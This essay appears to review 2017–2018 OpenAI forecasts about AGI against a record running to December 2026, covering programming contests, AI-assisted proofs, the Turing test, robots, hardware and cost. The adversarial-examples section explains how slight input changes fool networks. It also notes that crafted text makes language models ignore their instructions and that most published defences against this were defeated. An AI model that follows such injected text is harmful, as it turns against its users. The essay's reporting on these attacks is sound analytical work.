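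Sutton thinks a system that stops learning is fundamentally flawed. He said in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that "all learning is continual" and that it is strange for the field to need a special name for it. He and Javed argue that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. The technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which gradient descent on new material changes the weights that stored the old material. Sutton thinks a modified form of backpropagation can fix this. If he is right, the solution is a new way of training a neural network, and the broad form of the thesis survives.

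Sutskever would go further and change the goal. He argues that people don't meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, because no one can do most jobs without first learning how. He imagines releasing a system like a very bright 15-year-old, which would then learn medicine or programming. On that view, a system that had mastered every test before release might still lack the ability to learn new work, which is what makes people useful.

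Seven months after Patel's conversation with Amodei, AI agents were doing months of a mathematician's work in days. In November, Patel said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, but "it can't be my video editor".

### Tasks that nobody can mark

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check whether an answer is correct, and much of the work people do can't be checked that way. Amodei said this was his one small doubt, even on a long timescale. His examples were planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery as fundamental as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and writing a novel. He was almost sure that training on checkable tasks would carry over to such work, because Anthropic was already seeing it happen.

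Sutskever sees less transfer from training tasks to other work. He described a model that, when asked to fix a bug, introduces a second one, and when told about the second, brings back the first. He suspects that companies, without quite meaning to, choose training tasks with published tests in mind, so that models' scores overstate how useful they are. LeCun would add that code and mathematics are the easy cases because they consist of fairly predictable sequences, unlike most of what happens in the physical world.

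In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), researchers outside the largest companies held intermediate views. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra described how progress could fall short. Models might excel at everything people turn into a test or practice task and still fail at real work, like a robot trained only in simulation. He thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent. John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, has watched the same cycle repeat. A new model amazes people, who call it AGI, but after a month of use it starts to seem dumb. Each model closes some gaps, and then the remaining weaknesses slow the work.

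Practicing in a wider range of simulations greatly improved the robot hand but never made it reliable. Amodei is betting that language models are different because their training is much more varied.

The doubt may matter less for AI research. Patel argues that this work includes many things a program can measure, such as the loss on unseen text or how fast a system masters a video game that is new to it. Models that are good only at checkable tasks might therefore find the learning methods that people like Sutskever say are missing. In 2017 Sutskever expected human researchers with big computers to find them.

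AI models' contribution to research has grown quickly. In February 2026 Amodei guessed that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by 15–20%, compared with perhaps 5% six months before. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the pace of AI research at Anthropic had doubled by October, mainly because of automation. The true figure could be anything from a 30% increase to a tripling (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*). Anthropic did not let METR publish the company's own assessment of how much progress came from fundamental breakthroughs in algorithms and how much from better training.

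## The 2017 forecasts beside the record to December 2026

In his July 2017 email to Musk, Sutskever made several forecasts with deadlines, and Brockman added two more on 31 January 2018. Most of the deadlines had passed by the time OpenAI published both emails in December 2024, so OpenAI probably did not choose the emails to make the two men look prescient.

| Forecast | Due | Record to December 2026 | How late |
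|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples solved | End of August 2017 | Attackers still fool networks | Over 9 years, still open |
| Robotics "completely solved" | July 2020 | No reliable general-purpose robot | Over 6 years, still open |
| AI solves a long-standing open theorem | July 2020 | Unit distance problem, May 2026 | Almost 6 years |
| AI consistently wins programming contests | July 2020 | Major wins from September 2025 to summer 2026 | 5 to 6 years |
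| Convincing chatbots | July 2020 | Google's Meena in January 2020, ChatGPT in November 2022 | On time in the laboratory, over 2 years late for the public |
| No program passes the Turing test | Until July 2020 | GPT-4.5 passed a short version in 2025 | Correct |
| Hardware 10 times faster every year | 2021 to 2022 | About 8 to 90 times faster in total after five years | Not reached |
| Overnight runs big enough for a chance at AGI | July 2021 at the earliest | Runs of roughly the implied size took about a day in 2026 | About 5 years |
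| The right algorithm for AGI | 2023 to 2025 | No agreed AGI | At least a year, still open |
| AGI for under $10 billion in hardware | No date | Depends on which hardware counts | Undecided |
| Brockman: safety solved "in broad strokes" | January 2021 | Unsolved | Almost 6 years, still open |
| Brockman: AGI possible within ten years | January 2028 | Undecided | Not yet due |

### Programming contests

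In early 2022, a year and a half after Sutskever's deadline, DeepMind's AlphaCode did about as well as the median entrant in online programming contests. AI systems began to beat the best human contestants in 2025. That September, an OpenAI system entered the world finals of the ICPC, a contest for university teams, and solved all 12 problems within the students' five-hour limit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. The best student team solved 11.

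People could still win some other contests, such as the 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo. An OpenAI model led the division for open-ended optimisation tasks for most of its ten hours, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak overtook it at the end. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to enter the other division, which sets mathematical problems with exact solutions.

A year later OpenAI won both divisions, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The organisers had picked an optimisation task meant to favour humans, but Dębiak guessed that they would have needed at least a few more days to match the program's score. In the mathematical division, the program solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists a prize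 of 600,000 yen for anyone who beat the program and finished first. The organisers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards instead.

OpenAI sponsored that event, so a result from another team is useful confirmation. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system that attempted the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school students. Under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, the system scored 535.4 out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the best student.

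Ginsburg's tests on the previous year's problems show how much training and extra work during the contest each contribute to such scores. A model with 30 billion weights scored 130 points before special training and 291 after training on 22,000 selected problems, a gain of 161. When a surrounding program had it write many solutions, test them and improve them, it gained another 177 points and scored 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. The rules limited time and submissions, but many copies of a model can work at once, an advantage that students don't have.

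"Consistently" is a vague standard, but the summer of 2026 is a reasonable date for when it was met. The wins also contradict Chollet's 2017 view of programming.

### Open mathematical problems

In his forecast about a theorem, Sutskever presumably meant a system that learns, and the clearest first case for such a system is the unit distance problem. Taken literally, the forecast had already come true twenty years earlier, in 1996, when a symbolic program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s.

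Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that changing the grid's spacing gives more. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so by Pythagoras's theorem a point inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65. If the grid is shrunk until that distance is 1, n points give about 8n pairs. Numbers with more such sums give more pairs, but the number of pairs per point grows very slowly with n. Erdős conjectured that, for any fixed δ above zero, no arrangement gives n^(1+δ) pairs once n is large enough.

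OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had found arrangements that do. Erdős's grid corresponds to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. This exponent is so small that n^0.014 doesn't reach 2 until n is about 3 × 10²¹, but the new arrangements eventually overtake every grid of Erdős's kind.

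OpenAI was testing the model, a general-purpose one, on a collection of Erdős's problems, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. One of them, Thomas Bloom, asked whether the proof had taught anyone something new about the problem and answered with "a moderated yes", because number theory turned out to be more useful in geometry than people had suspected. The model refuted a conjecture rather than proving one, but few people would count that against Sutskever's forecast.

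Harder problems were solved within six months. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gave a proof that it can. The problem was one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each in 2000.

The machine's share of the credit is harder to judge. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) summarises a complaint by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. He and Alpöge had worked on the problem for almost a year, with extensive help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI began its own attempt after hearing rumours on 1 September that two of the prize problems had been solved. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model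 had been trained on his Codex sessions, and says he got no answer. The answer matters a great deal for judging how independently the model worked, but less for judging the forecast, because both teams relied on AI.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from a standard estimate. Alpöge released his proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of code. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks:

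- The formal statement, which experts had already examined, says what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
- Two separate tools found that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

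These checks establish that the hypothesis is true but don't explain why. According to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), Alpöge said that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, about four times Landymore's figure. The work took much more human guidance than the unit distance result. Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). By contrast, most of the 377 mathematical results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each, according to a report Torres cites.

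Sutskever was almost six years too optimistic about mathematics, but people with much better information were later too pessimistic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof was announced, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

### Chatbots and the Turing test

Sutskever's most accurate forecast was that by July 2020 there would be convincing chatbots but no program that passed the Turing test. In January 2020 Google described Meena, a network trained on public conversations from social media. Human judges rated 79% of the full system's replies as both sensible and specific, compared with 86% for people. Google didn't release Meena, and the public didn't get a chatbot that most people found convincing until ChatGPT in November 2022.

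In the Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a program, then decides which is the person. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a controlled version in 2025 with 284 participants. Each judge talked to a person and a program at once for five minutes.

| Program | How often judges took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a particular character | 73% |
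| GPT-4.5 with minimal instructions | 36% |
| ELIZA, a hand-written program from the 1960s | 23% |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, when random guessing would have produced 50%, so it seemed human to them more often than the real people did. It had been instructed to behave like a shy young person who spends a lot of time online, and without those instructions most judges correctly identified it as the program. Alan Turing wrote in 1950 of five minutes of questioning, but a longer conversation with an expert would be a much harder test.

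ELIZA mostly turned the user's statements back into questions, yet it fooled 23% of the judges, which is a reason to doubt that the test measures intelligence. Critics such as Marcus had long said that the test rewards tricks, so a chatbot passing it doesn't contradict their views.

### Robots

The prediction that robotics would be "completely solved" in three years was bold, and it looks the worst of the forecasts today. In 2019, OpenAI's own robot hand finished a full Rubik's Cube sequence in two of ten trials.

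Later robots are much more versatile. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested a wheeled robot in homes that were new to it, where it tidied kitchens and bedrooms with partial success. That October another company, 1X, began taking orders for a $20,000 household humanoid. 1X had not solved robotics, since it planned to have people steer the robot remotely through chores it had not learned.

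These robots also run on neural networks, and Physical Intelligence built its network from a model pre-trained on images and text. Robotics has therefore not moved to a rival method, but it has advanced much more slowly than programming or mathematics, where a computer can check millions of attempts a day without damaging equipment.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to fool a network. For instance, a network may label an altered photograph of a panda a gibbon, even though the photograph looks the same to a person. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI's defence against them was starting to work on ImageNet and that "we will completely solve the problem" by the end of August, seven weeks later.

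Simple arithmetic shows why this was optimistic. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a network multiplies each by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. An attacker who knows the weights changes every number by 0.004, too little to see, and always in the direction that raises the total:

150,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 6

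Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and move the total by about 0.015. The attacker's changes move it about 400 times as far because they all push in the same direction. Real networks are more complicated, but an attacker can still find the harmful direction by using gradient descent on the input, just as programmers use it on the weights to improve the network.

Defences have often failed soon after publication. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine that a leading conference had just accepted and broke six completely and one partly. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues set a record of about 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. Good networks score above 99% on the unaltered images. Language models have a similar weakness, because carefully chosen text can make them ignore their instructions. In 2025 researchers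 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences against such text and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time.

### How much faster the hardware became

Sutskever wrote that there was "good reason to believe" deep learning hardware would speed up tenfold every year for four to five years. That rate would make it 10,000 times faster after four years and 100,000 times faster after five. He wrote that the gain would come from new chips that did more calculations in parallel rather than from smaller transistors.

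Nvidia's V100 chip, announced two months before the email, could do up to 125 trillion operations a second at the reduced precision that suits neural networks. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, could do about 990 trillion, or eight times as many, for roughly three times the price. It may be fairer to Sutskever to start from the older GPUs that laboratories were using in mid-2017, which could do about 11 trillion at full precision. The gain is then about 90 times, still less than a thousandth of the gain he forecast for five years.

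In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn, Lennart Heim and Gökçe Aydos of Epoch AI found that, across many chips compared at a fixed precision, speed doubled every 2.3 years and speed per dollar every 2.1 years. The table lists these rates beside the forecast, along with the fourfold yearly growth that Sevilla and colleagues found in the compute used for leading training runs.

| | Gain after 4 years | Gain after 5 years |
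|---|---|---|
| Sutskever's forecast | 10,000 times | 100,000 times |
| Speed per chip | 3.3 times | 4.5 times |
| Speed per dollar | 3.7 times | 5.2 times |
| Compute of leading training runs | 256 times | 1,024 times |

Most of the growth in the last row came from buying more chips and running them longer. Sutskever was right that parallel hardware would matter, but much of the parallelism came from connecting tens of thousands of chips, which costs far more than making each one faster.

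His forecast of overnight runs depended on the faster chips. Suppose OpenAI had received the 5,000 GPUs he wanted, and each managed 5 trillion operations a second in practice. A 12-hour run would then do

5,000 × (5 × 10¹²) × 43,200 seconds ≈ 10²¹ operations

Four years of tenfold growth would raise this to 10²⁵, the estimate Patel quoted for GPT-4. Sutskever's forecast therefore implied that OpenAI could train something like GPT-4 overnight in July 2021. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and the run probably took months. If each of the 100,000 GPUs that trained GPT-6 Astra does 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is realistic for recent chips, together they could do 10²⁵ operations in a little over a day. So the ability to do a run of this size in about a day arrived about five years after his earliest date.

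### The price and date of AGI

Sutskever's $10 billion limit is hard to judge without knowing what to count. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the hardware used to train GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million to buy. The machine that trained Astra cost about $4 billion, assuming $40,000 per GPU, including its share of the network and other equipment. If one of the next few models is AGI, the machine for its final training run might not cost much more than $10 billion.

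But a final run is only part of the expense. OpenAI was already spending an estimated $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, so two years of experiments would use up Sutskever's budget. In January 2025 the company and its partners announced plans to invest $500 billion in data centres over four years. Much of that capacity is used to serve customers rather than to build the first AGI, but Sutskever's figure was clearly too low as an estimate of how much OpenAI would have to raise. Musk's demand in December 2018 for "billions per year immediately" was a better guide.

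Sutskever gave July 2021 as the earliest time when a laboratory might have "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", and only if it had the right algorithm. He thought finding that algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments, which puts AGI between 2023 and 2025. In September 2026, Brockman still thought AGI might take one more model after Astra.

Brockman was more cautious in January 2018. He told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince "reputable people" that AGI "can really happen in the next ≤10 years". He was partly reporting on fundraising, and he claimed only that AGI was possible in that time, so its absence in January 2028 would not prove him wrong. It was still a bold claim to make to donors when the average respondent in the 2016 survey gave a 50% chance only by 2061. Brockman also wrote that OpenAI had identified a few limitations that made deep learning need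 more experience than a person does. Amodei and Sutskever were still discussing that problem with Patel eight years later.

Brockman's forecast about safety was more clearly wrong. He thought OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in outline, within three years. In July 2023 the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence were still unsolved, and OpenAI set up a team under Sutskever and Leike to solve them in four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both men resigned.

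### Timing, route and direction

Sutskever expected the successes in programming and mathematics about six years too early, and slower growth in compute explains only part of the delay. In his three-year forecasts, he assumed that compute would grow tenfold a year, or 1,000-fold in total. The compute used in leading training runs grew fourfold a year, and at that rate a 1,000-fold increase takes five years, which moves the deadline from 2020 to 2022. Researchers presumably spent the other four years learning how to use the compute. This estimate is rough because he never said how much compute any of these achievements would require.

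He was also wrong about the method. The models that won the contests and refuted Erdős's conjecture had first learned to predict text rather than to compete in a simulation. OpenAI used thousands of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, but they were working on a shared task, not competing.

A mistake about direction, where some other kind of system had done what neural networks could not, would be more serious for the 2017 thesis. That hasn't happened, even on the forecasts that failed. The most capable household robots and the image classifiers that best resist attack are also neural networks.

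Critics who thought that neural networks needed new learning methods, such as LeCun and Hassabis, can accept nearly everything in the record, including the delays. Marcus's view also fits the failures well. In 2018 he said he distrusted neural networks partly because they were easy to fool, and he can credit Lean with part of the Riemann proof. The unit distance result fits his position less well, because OpenAI used a general-purpose model without a proof-search system built around it, and people checked the argument.

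In 2022 Marcus offered Musk a bet that AGI would not exist by 2029, and named five things he thought AI would still be unable to do. One was to translate any published proof into a form that a computer can check. This now looks achievable, since Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6 Astra helped do it for the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours. Another was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which AI still seems unable to do in 2026.

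Researchers in the wider field misjudged whether robotics or theorem proving would come first. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, they typically expected robots to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, and machines to prove publishable theorems routinely by about 2060. Sutskever had expected both robotics and a major theorem by the same date.
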